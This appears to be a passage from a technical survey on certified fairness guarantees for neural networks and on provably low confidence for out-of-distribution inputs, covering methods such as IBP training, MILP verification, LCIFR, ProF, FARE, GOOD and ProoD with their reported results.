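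Wicker and colleagues also tested a model trained on Californians on people from other states. They computed the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states and set γ to the upper quartile, which was 0.15 for Employ and 0.4 for Coverage. The bound therefore does not apply to shifts as large as those between about a quarter of the pairs. They also computed the average local bound in each of the other states. The lower bound closely followed the average in the worst state, and the upper bound lay above it, with a smaller gap for networks trained with L-DIF or U-DIF. Shifts between survey years were milder than shifts between states.

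The main table shows a similar gap between real and worst-case shifts. With U-DIF, the highest average local bound on any observed shift was 0.002 on Income, 0.006 on Employ and 0.042 on Coverage, against distributional bounds of 0.042, 0.067 and 0.071. Both sets of numbers come from IBP. These real shifts were milder than the distributional bounds allow for, but the comparison does not measure how large the true violations were.

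The appendix also reports three common measures of group fairness. Demographic parity compares the rates of positive predictions for men and women, equal opportunity compares those rates among people whose true label is positive, and equalised odds compares error rates in both classes. Wicker and colleagues conclude that distributional training improves group fairness more often than not, with some marked exceptions. Across three measures on three data sets, U-DIF improved on an ordinary network in five of the nine cases, L-DIF in three and F-IBP in two. All three methods made every measure worse on Coverage, where the gap in equal opportunity rose from 0.008 to about 0.054 with each method.

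### The dispute over fair metrics

All these guarantees depend on a similarity metric, and if the metric is wrong, they protect the wrong people. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, argue that defining an agreed measure of similarity would itself require solving a hard fairness problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats similarity between people as an essentially contested idea, with several legitimate meanings that depend on context. On that view, there may be no correct metric. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that task-specific metrics are still rare in practice, and that auditors usually compare people with their nearest neighbours in the raw features.

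Zhang and Sun avoid the problem by doing without a metric. They require only that the prediction stay the same when sensitive attributes such as race or gender change and everything else stays fixed. This leaves little to dispute, but a model can satisfy it and still rely on features that stand in for race or gender.

Most replies try to learn the metric from people. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2019) used absolute ratings of individuals in a data set on reoffending, partly because such ratings often exist already. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relied mainly on comparisons of whether person i is more similar to j or to k. That method also needs a few numerical judgements of distance and assumes the comparisons contain no mistakes.

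Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop both requirements. They assume that an expert picks k as the closer person with probability

exp(d²(i, j)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

If the squared distances are 2 to person j and 1 to person k, the expert picks k 73% of the time. The algorithm roughly estimates all the pairwise distances, derives a starting matrix from them, and improves it by gradient descent. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true matrix as the number of people grows. They also trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric and measured their fairness under the true one. On five data sets, the two fairness scores never differed by more than 0.6%.

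No human experts took part in these experiments. The "true" metric was a random matrix, and a computer generated the answers from the same formula that the algorithm assumes. The results show that the method can recover such a metric if one exists, but not whether people's judgements of similarity follow one. The method also involves many questions, and the algorithm received about 840,000 answers in the synthetic tests with 120 people.

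Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, notes that human judges may have implicit biases, which a metric learned from them can encode. Collecting more answers would not remove this problem. The model of Olson and colleagues allows for random mistakes, which average out, but the algorithm would learn a prejudice shared by most of the judges as part of the metric.

In theory, small errors in a metric have a limited effect. Yurochkin and colleagues prove that an inaccurate metric adds at most LδcD²/√b to the error of their worst-case estimate, where L is the rate at which the loss can change with fair distance, δc is the relative error in squared distance, D is the diameter of the feature space and b is the movement budget. With L = D = 1, a budget of 0.01 and an error of 1%, the extra term is 0.1. More training data does not reduce this term unless the metric also improves.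 The result also assumes that there is an exact metric from which the learned one deviates.

A box certificate can hold for more than one similarity metric. In the two-feature example, the box with half-widths 0.2 and 0.1 certifies the network for every metric whose ellipse of similar people fits inside the box. People who disagree about the off-diagonal entries of S can therefore share one certificate, as long as they agree on how far each feature may vary. The box covers all these metrics because it is larger than each ellipse, which also makes the bound conservative.

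Yeom and Fredrikson start with a finished model rather than a metric, look for the tightest metric under which the model is fair, and let people judge whether that metric is acceptable. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, the tightest metric in their family of weighted metrics is the sum over all features of |βᵢ| times the difference in feature i. If two job applicants who differ only in race are at distance 0 under this metric, the model does not use race directly. The method helps only if the family of metrics is simple. If any metric is allowed, the tightest one is the difference between the model's outputs, which gives the judges no new information.

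The tightest metric is hard to compute for neural networks, so Yeom and Fredrikson took weights from a logistic regression on the same data and smoothed the network to fit them. These weights show which features predict the outcome. If a protected attribute or a proxy for one predicts the outcome in biased data, it gets a large weight and the smoothed network may use it, so someone still has to inspect the weights and object to unfair ones.

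Fleisher's remaining arguments apply even to a carefully chosen metric. Choosing one requires moral judgements about which differences should count, so the metric cannot supply those judgements. In many tasks, the relevant values do not fit on a single scale. Similar treatment also does not guarantee fairness, since a model can treat similar people alike and harm all of them for no good reason. A network that gives every loan applicant the same near-zero chance of approval has a violation of 0 under any metric.

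## Fairness guarantees for every possible input

The local certificates of Wicker and colleagues compare one given person with everyone similar. A global certificate proves that

d(x′, x″) ≤ δ implies |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ ε, for every pair x′, x″ in the input space.

Plain IBP is poorly suited to proving fairness for every possible input. For example, if f(x) = x for inputs between 0 and 1, and similar inputs differ by at most δ = 0.1, then their outputs also differ by at most 0.1. But IBP computes the range [0, 1] for both f(x′) and f(x″), so its bound on the difference is 1. A box gives each coordinate its own range, so it can't encode the condition that x′ is close to x″. The bounds also have to hold over the whole input space, where many more ReLUs can switch on or off than in a small box around one person.

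### Searching over pairs of people

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) formulates the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. The program contains two copies of the network with the same weights, one for x′ and one for x″, and the solver searches for the similar pair whose outputs differ most.

A robustness check can ignore the final sigmoid, which turns a logit into a probability, because it preserves order, but a fairness check has to include it because the size of the difference between probabilities matters. Raising a logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.98 to 0.99. Benussi and colleagues therefore enclose the sigmoid between two piecewise linear functions, though the ReLUs need no approximation. With 32 grid points, the error is around 0.00001.

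The Mahalanobis distance is also nonlinear, so the method replaces the ellipse of permitted differences with a box. This box is aligned with the ellipse's axes, unlike the one Wicker and colleagues use, so it is tighter. In the two-feature example of the previous section, the ellipse fills 79% of this box and 52% of theirs. The method also doesn't need to invert the metric's matrix. In a direction to which the metric gives no weight, the two people may differ as much as the input space allows.

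The solver keeps an upper bound on the answer and lowers it as it works, so the bound is valid whenever the search stops. With a three-minute limit, Benussi and colleagues obtained useful bounds for networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units. They also report non-trivial bounds for much larger networks, though these seemed to loosen with size. Removing the sensitive features did not make the networks fair. At a fair distance of 0.25, the bounds for such networks already exceeded 0.5.

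To train a fairer network, the method runs a smaller version of the program for each training example. This finds the similar person whose output differs most from the example's, and the training loss includes that difference. SenSR uses a gradient search instead. Both methods cover only the neighbours of training examples, so the global guarantee comes from certifying the finished network.

The exact search is slow. A network with two layers of 16 units took 11.8 hours to train on Credit, a data set about payment defaults, compared with nine seconds for SenSR. The table shows the results for δ = 0.2, averaged over several training runs.

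| Data | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Global bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sensitive features removed | 83.1% | 71.8% | 0.848 |
| Adult | SenSR | 69.4% | 74.3% | 0.063 |
| Adult | MILP | 71.5% | 76.1% | 0.006 |
| Credit | Sensitive features removed | 81.7% | 64.8% | 0.230 |
| Credit | SenSR | 74.3% | 68.7% | 0.024 |
| Credit | MILP | 77.9% | 69.9% | 0.008 |
| German | Sensitive features removed | 75.1% | 62.3% | 0.090 |
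| German | SenSR | 70.5% | 71.9% | 0.107 |
| German | MILP | 68.5% | 71.9% | 0.002 |

Balanced accuracy is the more useful measure here because the classes are uneven. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

The bounds are harder to interpret because they apply to probabilities, not decisions. Dividing the last layer's weights and bias by 100 leaves every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 unchanged, since every logit keeps its sign, but it moves all the probabilities close to 0.5 and sharply shrinks the bound. A tight global bound makes some of this compression unavoidable. For example, two people who differ only in continuous features, at a fair distance of 2, are linked by ten steps of 0.2. With a bound of 0.006 per step, their probabilities can differ by at most 0.06.

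### When similar people must get the same decision

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) requires the network to assign the same class to any two similar people, defined as people who differ by at most δᵢ in each feature i. To check this, it places two copies of the network side by side and adds an output that equals 1 when the copies disagree. An unfair pair for the original network is then a single bad input for this "product network", so an existing sound and complete verifier can search for it.

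They test two versions of the requirement. In the stricter one, similar people may also differ slightly in numerical features such as age. If people aged 30 and 31 must get the same decision, and so must people aged 31 and 32, and so on, then age cannot affect the decision at all. The same holds for every other numerical feature, so a network can satisfy this version for every possible input only if its decisions ignore all numerical features, however small the tolerance is.

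The other version lets similar people differ only in sensitive attributes, so no such chain arises. For both versions, Khedr and Shoukry split the input space into parts, one for each combination of categorical features, and report the share of parts in which the verifier proves fairness. All parts count equally in this share, including those for combinations that nobody has.

Their experiments show how far local and global results can differ. On Adult, with features scaled to between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.03, the local certified share was 100% and the global share was 66%. The global share was 6.4% at a tolerance of 0.05 and 66.4% at 0.1, which is puzzling because, by the chain argument, the answer for a fixed network should be the same at every positive tolerance. The figures may come from different networks, or from checks that ran out of time.

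Khedr and Shoukry add a bound on |f(x′) − f(x″)| to the training loss. This bound covers all pairs in the input space, similar or not, much like the IBP bound of 1 in the opening example. Reducing it to zero would make the network's output constant, so they give it a small weight and run the verifier after training. The networks have two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units each.

When only sensitive attributes could differ, the certified share on Adult rose from 1.8% to 97.9%, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.3%. On Law School, a dataset about law students and the bar exam, the share rose from 34.2% to 70.1%, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 84.9%. A penalty computed only around the training examples did better there on both measures, with a share of 86.5% and an accuracy of 86.7%.

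In the stricter version, training raised the certified share on Adult from 6.4% to 100%, again with 82.3% accuracy. If the proof covers the full range of the numerical features, this network's output depends only on categorical features such as occupation. On Law School, the stricter version reduced accuracy to 79.9% and still left almost half of the parts uncertified.

### Encoders that bring similar people together

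*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) avoids the chain by certifying one person at a time. Its method, LCIFR, also divides the work between two parties. A data producer trains an encoder that turns each person's data into a short list of numbers, called a code. A data consumer, such as a team within the same company, trains a classifier on the codes.

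A regulator first writes the similarity rule as a logical formula. For example, two people may count as similar if they share all categorical features except race and each numerical feature differs by at most α. During training, the producer uses a gradient search to find similar people whose codes are too far apart, then adjusts the encoder to bring those codes closer.

The certificate for a person x has two steps:

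1. The producer solves a mixed-integer program to find r, the largest distance in any coordinate between the code of x and the code of a similar person.
2. The consumer proves that the classifier gives the same class to every code in the box of radius r around the code of x.

Everyone similar to x then gets the same class as x. The consumer needs only the code and r, and never sees the original data or the similarity rule. The box can contain codes that no one similar to x has, so the check can fail for people the network treats fairly.

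Each proof applies to one person rather than the whole input space, but it can be attempted for anyone who applies. On average it took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person, depending on the data set. A person close to the decision boundary may get no certificate, but this does not affect anyone else's certificate. A lender could send people without a certificate to a human reviewer.

The encoder in most of the experiments had one hidden layer of 20 units, and the classifier was a logistic regression. Under a rule that combined categorical and numerical differences, the share of people in the test set with a certificate rose from 47.5% to 97.6% on Adult, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.3%. On Crime, which concerns violent crime rates, the share rose from 6.2% to 63.3%. On Law School it reached only 28.9%, which Ruoss and colleagues attribute to the low weight they gave to fairness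 in training. The codes can also be reused for other predictions. On a data set of health records, the certified share was between 86.1% and 98.4% for classifiers of five labels that the encoder had not been trained to predict.

Images need a different notion of similarity, because two photographs that differ only in a person's skin tone can differ in thousands of pixels. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, define similarity through Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a vector and back without loss. They find a direction in the vector space along which an attribute such as skin tone changes. Images are similar to a given image if their vectors lie on a short line segment through its vector along this direction.

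Their method, LASSI, trains an encoder to give all points on the segment nearly the same code. Exact optimisation is too slow for networks of this size, so LASSI uses randomised smoothing twice. Smoothing the encoder gives a distance within which the codes of all similar images lie, and smoothing the classifier gives a distance within which its decision stays the same. If the second distance is larger than the first, all the similar images get the same class.

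As usual with smoothing, the certificate holds only with high probability. If each of the two steps fails with a probability of at most 0.001, the probability that either fails is at most 0.002. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, so the operator has to add the noise and average the results in deployment. Finally, the guarantee depends on the generative model. If moving along the skin-tone direction also makes a face look older, the certificate covers those altered faces rather than the ones the regulator intended. Peychev and colleagues report that LASSI increased certified fairness by up to 90% without much loss of accuracy.

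### Training that is meant to preserve fairness

Zhang and Sun define similar people as those who differ only in sensitive attributes. They try to get a global fairness guarantee without verifying the trained network. To do this, they start from a network that a verifier has proved fair, then train it with a method meant to keep it fair at every update.

The starting networks have weights close to zero. The verifier proved all six of them fair, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. In an earlier study, it proved none of 25 ordinary trained classifiers fair. The starting network for census data was 75.4% accurate, about what a constant prediction would achieve, so there was probably little unfairness to rule out.

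Training then uses randomised response, a technique from survey research in which people sometimes give a random answer to a sensitive question. Before each gradient computation, the algorithm keeps a person's true attribute with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with one of the other values. With two values and γ = 0, p is one half, and the attribute becomes a coin flip.

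The theory rests on a lemma about a single update. According to the lemma, a fair network stays fair if, for each weight, the derivative of the output either sums to zero over the sensitive values or is the same for all of them. A small example shows that this is not enough. Let the output be wx + vs, where s is −1 or +1 for the two groups, and start with w = v = 0. The lemma's conditions hold because the derivative with respect to v is s, which sums to zero over the two groups, and the derivative with respect to w is x, which is the same for both.

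Training on two people, one with s = +1 and a positive label and the other with s = −1 and a negative label, makes the output depend on the group. With logistic loss and learning rate η, the first update changes v from 0 to 0.5η. The lemma accounts only for the derivative of the output, but the update also depends on the labels, which here differ between the groups.

Randomised response removes this effect on average. With a coin flip for each person, v changes by +0.5η with probability 1/4, by −0.5η with probability 1/4, and not at all with probability 1/2. The expected change is zero, but half the time the network still becomes unfair. More data makes the typical change smaller but not exactly zero, and any nonzero v can change the decision for someone close enough to the cut-off.

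The main theorem is therefore only that the updated network is "expected to be individually fair". Its proof uses an approximation for small steps, and a further bound limits the probability of large deviations. A later proposition omits the word "expected" and is stated as a guarantee, but the preceding results support only a statement about the average update under randomised training. The randomisation stops when training ends, and the deployed network receives each person's true attribute, so the argument does not prove that this network is fair.

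The measured results are still good. Zhang and Sun changed the sensitive attribute of every person in the test sets, and no prediction changed in any of nine combinations of data set and attribute. Accuracy averaged 0.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The largest drop, from 72.5% to 67.8%, was on the reoffending data set Compas. The standard network had five hidden layers of 64 to 4 units, and the method also ran on a network with 8.4 million parameters. Training on census data took 122 seconds, compared with 497 seconds for LCIFR.

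The comparison with LCIFR on the Law School data set needs some caution. Zhang and Sun report that 25.6% of people are treated fairly under ordinary training and 51.1% under LCIFR. Ruoss and colleagues had reported the same two figures for this data set, but as the shares of people certified to be treated fairly. If these are the same measurements, they are lower limits on the share treated fairly, and many of the people counted as unfairly treated may only lack a certificate.

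A much simpler way to meet this definition is also available, which is to train a network without the sensitive attribute, so that its prediction cannot change when the attribute changes. The operator of an existing network can get the same guarantee by entering one fixed value of the attribute for everyone.

### Repairing a trained network

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) corrects an already trained network. Its two-stage method, ProF, takes a repair set of 100 people and changes the network's weights until everyone similar to any of them gets the same decision as that person.

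The first stage changes all the layers except the last. For each person in the repair set, interval bounds give a box that contains the last hidden layer's values for everyone similar to them. A wide box means the network may be treating similar people differently. Gradient descent shrinks the boxes, while an ordinary loss on at most 500 training examples preserves accuracy. This usually reduces unfairness but does not guarantee fairness, since some boxes may still cross the decision boundary.

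The second stage changes the last layer as little as possible, subject to the condition that each person's whole set lies on one side of the boundary. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂).

The decision is positive if y is at least 0. The protected feature x₁ can take any value from 0 to 8, and x₂ may vary by 1. The person at (4, 0) has y = 0.2, but the similar person at (8, 1) has y = −0.6 and gets the opposite decision.

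Interval bounds put both h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 14. To keep y from going negative when both equal 14, the repair has to change the two weights from −0.1 to about −0.036. But h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 14, because their sum never exceeds 16. ProF therefore uses linear relaxation, which bounds the sum at 19.6, so weights of −0.051 are enough, while an exact calculation would allow −0.0625. Tighter bounds mean a smaller change to the network and less risk to its accuracy.

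The solver needs one on/off variable for each person in the repair set, which sets the side of the decision boundary that person falls on. The number of these variables does not grow with the network, which helps the method scale. A solution always exists, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero gives everyone the same decision. The method therefore always succeeds fully on the repair set, and the results that matter are the network's remaining accuracy and its decisions for people outside that set.

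Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. On average, 9.2% of the people in the repair set initially got a different decision from a similar person, and the repair reduced this share to zero. The share fell from 10.6% to 0.43% in the full data sets and from 4.8% to 0.33% among 100,000 random points from the input space. The repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The best competing method, which offers no proof, took about one second and left 3.0% of the people in the full data sets with unfair decisions.

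The proof covers only the 100 people and those similar to them, and the other figures are measurements. Dedicated search tools still found violations in many of the repaired networks, though on average only 5% to 16% as many as before the repair. In further tests, people still counted as similar if they also differed slightly in a non-sensitive feature, for example by one hour of work per week. Under this rule, entering the same protected attribute value for everyone would not guarantee fairness. ProF again removed every violation in the repair set, and the share in the full data sets fell from 6.7% to 0.5%.

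### Why group fairness needs its own guarantee

A network can treat every pair of similar people alike and still accept far more men than women. Suppose a bank approves applicants who earn at least $30,000 and ignores everything else. Two people with the same income always get the same decision, whatever their gender, so the rule satisfies individual fairness for every input. But if 60% of the men who apply and 30% of the women earn that much, the bank accepts men at twice the rate of women.

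Individual fairness limits the gap between groups only if the groups are alike. If the bank could pair every man with a different woman who counts as similar, the groups' average outputs could differ by at most ε. In the example, at least 30 of the men above the cut-off have no such counterpart. Equal acceptance rates don't guarantee individual fairness either. A bank that accepts 30 men and 30 women chosen at random has equal acceptance rates, but people with the same income get different decisions.

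Benussi and colleagues' networks show the same separation in practice. On Adult, exact training reduced the global bound on individual unfairness from 0.848 to 0.006, but the gap in equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates, fell only from 0.663 to 0.600. SenSR had a looser individual bound, 0.063, but a smaller equalised-odds gap, 0.550.

*FARE* (2022) bounds a group fairness measure directly. Like LCIFR, it encodes people's data before passing it to a classifier, but it allows only a limited number of codes. A decision tree sorts people into leaves, and the classifier receives only the leaf each person is in. The certificate limits the gap in acceptance rates between two groups for any classifier that uses these codes, even one designed to discriminate.

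Suppose there are three leaves. The first contains 50% of the men and 30% of the women, the second 30% of each, and the third 20% of the men and 40% of the women. A classifier that wants to favour men as much as possible accepts the first leaf and rejects the third, which gives a gap of 20 percentage points. Accepting the second leaf adds the same amount to both rates. In general, if pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of the two groups in leaf j, the largest possible gap is

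½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|.

The true shares are unknown, so FARE estimates them from a sample and adds a margin for sampling error. The bound then holds with high probability for the population that the sample represents. This works only because the number of leaves is limited. If almost everyone had a different code, as with an ordinary neural encoder, a sample would not be enough to estimate how the two groups are distributed over the codes.

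The certificate gives no guarantee for individuals. Two people with almost identical data can fall on opposite sides of a split in the tree, and a classifier may then accept one and reject the other. The bound may also fail if the mix of applicants changes, because the shares in the leaves change with it, whereas a global individual certificate remains valid for any population.

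## Guaranteed low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

When an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it belongs to none of the training classes, the network's confidence has to be low, so that an operator can set a threshold and refer anything below it to a person. Fairness certificates don't guarantee this. They limit how much a network's output can differ between similar people, but a network can be 99% confident on an OOD input and all similar inputs. With K classes, confidence can never fall below 1/K, which is 10% for a classifier of the ten digits.

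### Why ReLU networks are confident far from their data

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that such networks become overconfident far from their training data. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others then keeps growing, so the probability of its class approaches 1.

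For example, if two classes have logits 0.5α and 0.2α, the confidence is 57% at α = 1, 95% at α = 10 and 99.8% at α = 20. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the same confidence is reached at a larger α. The theorem holds for almost every x if no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

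Pixel values are bounded, so no image is arbitrarily far from the training data and the theorem does not apply directly. Ordinary image classifiers are still overconfident on unfamiliar images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and showed it CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from 100 other classes. Its average confidence was 79.0% on CIFAR-100 and 73.2% on pure noise.

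### Training on outlier images

One remedy is to include outliers in the training data and penalise the network for assigning any class a higher probability than the others on them. Outlier Exposure (OE), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does this with a large collection of natural photographs. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, it reduced average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 79.0% to 31.6%.

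OE lowers the confidence on the outlier images but not necessarily on images very close to them. An attacker can take a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, and use PGD to raise the network's confidence in any class. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this with a radius of 0.01, at which the changes are hardly visible, and the OE network became overconfident. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* that this attack targets the detector and not the classification. It follows the gradient of the detection score, which here is the confidence.

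Hein and colleagues had seen the same weakness around noise images and proposed ACET, which applies adversarial training to outliers. For each outlier, PGD searches the surrounding box for the input with the highest confidence, and training then lowers the confidence at that input. Like other adversarial training, ACET provides no guarantee.

### Clean, attacked and guaranteed AUC

Researchers usually measure outlier detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen normal image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen outlier. Perfect separation gives 100%, and random scores give 50%.

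The clean AUC uses the outliers as they are. The attacked AUC uses the highest confidence that an attack found in the box around each outlier, and the guaranteed AUC uses a proven upper limit on the confidence in that box. The normal images stay unaltered in all three.

Suppose two normal images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two outliers have 0.5 and 0.3. The normal image has the higher confidence in all four pairs, so the clean AUC is 100%. If an attack raises the outliers to 0.7 and 0.5, the normal image is higher in three pairs, and the AUC falls to 75%. If the proven upper limits on the outliers' confidences are 0.95 and 0.65, the normal image is guaranteed to be higher in only one pair, so the AUC is at least 25%. The true worst-case AUC is therefore between 25% and 75%.

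Attacks are an especially unreliable way to test for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Training against outliers tends to make a network's output completely flat around them, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points and also tried images that had fooled other networks. Without those images, some methods would have looked much more robust than they were.

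### From interval bounds to a cap on confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), trains the network to keep a proven cap on confidence low in the whole box around each outlier. The probability of class k can be written in terms of differences between logits:

pₖ = 1 / Σₗ exp(−(fₖ − fₗ)),

where the sum runs over all K classes, including k itself. Raising any of these differences raises pₖ. IBP supplies an upper bound Dₖₗ on each difference over the box, and inserting these bounds gives

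confidence ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−Dₖₗ).

GOOD merges the last linear layer with each comparison between classes, as Gowal and colleagues do. An outlier has no true class to compare with the others, so GOOD must bound the difference for every pair of classes in both directions.

For example, if there are three classes and the one with the highest cap has bounds of 0 against itself and 0.5 and 0.8 against the others, the exponentials of the negated bounds are 1, 0.61 and 0.45. These add up to 2.06, so the cap is 1/2.06, or about 0.49. The lowest possible cap with three classes is about 0.33.

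The certificates use this formula, but early in training the bounds are so large that minimising it fails numerically. Training therefore uses a looser cap, which replaces every exponential in the sum with the smallest one. If D is the largest bound for any pair of classes, the looser cap is exp(D)/K. In the example, D = 0.8, so the looser cap is 2.23/3, or about 0.74. This cap can exceed 1, which would make it useless as a certificate, but reducing D still lowers the true confidence. Both caps reach their minimum of 1/K when all the logits are provably equal throughout the box.

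D can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so GOOD dampens it with a logarithm:

loss on an outlier = ln(1 + D²/2).

At D = 1,000 this loss is only 13.1. For small D it is close to D²/2, so training can still make fine adjustments near the end. The total loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on normal images plus κ times this term. Both κ and the radius r have to increase slowly, because adding the full outlier loss at once makes the network assign equal probabilities to all classes on every input, and it does not recover.

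Some outliers look too much like normal images for a low confidence cap to make sense. The outlier set for CIFAR-10 was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. Even after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, it still contained other pictures of the same kinds of object. Forcing low confidence on those also lowers it on normal images. In each training batch, the quantile variant of GOOD therefore applies the loss over the box only to the outliers for which that loss is lowest. For the rest, it penalises confidence only at the image itself. With 128 outliers in a batch, GOOD80 uses the box for the 102 with the lowest loss, and GOOD100 uses it for all of them.

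### What GOOD guarantees

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The training outliers always came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the outliers in the table come from data sets that the networks had not been trained on.

| Normal data, outliers, radius | Training | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
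| SVHN, CIFAR-100, r = 0.03 | OE | 95.5% | 100.0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100, r = 0.03 | ACET | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100, r = 0.03 | GOOD100 | 96.3% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, r = 0.01 | OE | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, r = 0.01 | ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, r = 0.01 | GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
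| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, r = 0.01 | GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| MNIST, letters, r = 0.3 | OE | 99.4% | 92.7% | 50.9% | 0% |
| MNIST, letters, r = 0.3 | ACET | 99.4% | 95.9% | 61.5% | 0% |
| MNIST, letters, r = 0.3 | GOOD100 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

A guaranteed AUC of 0% means only that IBP could prove nothing, which is its usual result on networks trained without it.

On SVHN the guarantee is nearly perfect. GOOD100's confidence averages 91.5% on house numbers, while its cap on confidence around CIFAR-100 images averages 16.7%. This is the easiest of the three tasks because house numbers look quite unlike most photographs.

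CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much harder to separate. GOOD80's worst-case AUC is between 42.3% and 48.2%, while OE's is at most 11.0%, so GOOD80 is provably better than OE under attack. The attacks used only 1,000 images per data set, which leaves some sampling error. GOOD80 may or may not be better than ACET, whose worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. GOOD80's guarantee is also weak, since a random score would have an AUC of 50% that no attack could lower. Its average confidence cap around CIFAR-100 images is 64.4%, about the same as its average confidence on normal images, 64.1%. GOOD100 guarantees an AUC slightly above 50%, but its clean AUC is lower than an ordinary network's 84.3%.

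On letters, GOOD100's proven results were much weaker than its measured ones. It had never been trained on letters, yet its clean AUC of 99.0% was the best result known to Bitterwolf and colleagues. Its average confidence on letters was 27.1%, compared with 75.0% for ACET and 87.9% for OE, and was highest on "i" and "l", which often look like a 1. But the average proven cap on its confidence in the boxes around the letters was 99.2%. At a radius of 0.3, an attacker can change each pixel by almost a third of its range, which may turn some letters into digits. The attack reduced the AUC to 53.8%, so the true worst-case AUC is between the proven minimum of 3.3% and 53.8%.

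### Why accuracy barely falls

GOOD80 reaches 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary network of the same design. IBP training for certified robustness on normal images reached only 71.2%, at the slightly smaller radius of 2/255. On SVHN, GOOD100 reaches 96.3%, compared with 85.2% for a network trained for certified robustness at r = 0.01.

The difference comes from where the boxes are. In certified robustness, they surround the normal training images, so the bounds have to be tight where the network must tell a cat from a dog. GOOD puts the boxes around outliers, where the ideal output is the same everywhere, so the bounds around normal images can stay loose. A constant output is easy to bound. If every neuron in a layer has a negative input throughout the box, ReLU sets them all to zero, the intervals shrink to single points, and IBP is exact from that layer on.

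The guarantee has drawbacks. GOOD80 separates unaltered outliers less well than OE, with a clean AUC of 85.6% against 92.4%. IBP also limits the method to fairly shallow networks, and its 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below the roughly 95% that deeper networks reach.

### A certified detector next to an ordinary classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this limit by using two networks. Their system, ProoD, has an ordinary deep classifier and a small detector that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is normal. If c_y(x) is the classifier's probability for class y, the system outputs

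p(y | x) = q(x) · c_y(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

The formula gives the classifier's output when the detector is sure that the input is normal, and a probability of about 1/K for every class when q is near zero. It never changes the order of the classes, so adding a detector to a finished classifier doesn't change its accuracy.

Since c_y is at most 1, a proven upper limit q̄ on the detector's output over a box also limits the final confidence:

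confidence ≤ 1/K + q̄ · (K − 1)/K.

With ten classes and q̄ = 0.2, the confidence stays below 0.28 even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain. IBP needs to bound only one number here, whereas GOOD bounds a difference for every pair of classes. The detector is a two-class network trained with an ordinary loss on normal images and a loss on the IBP upper bound for outliers.

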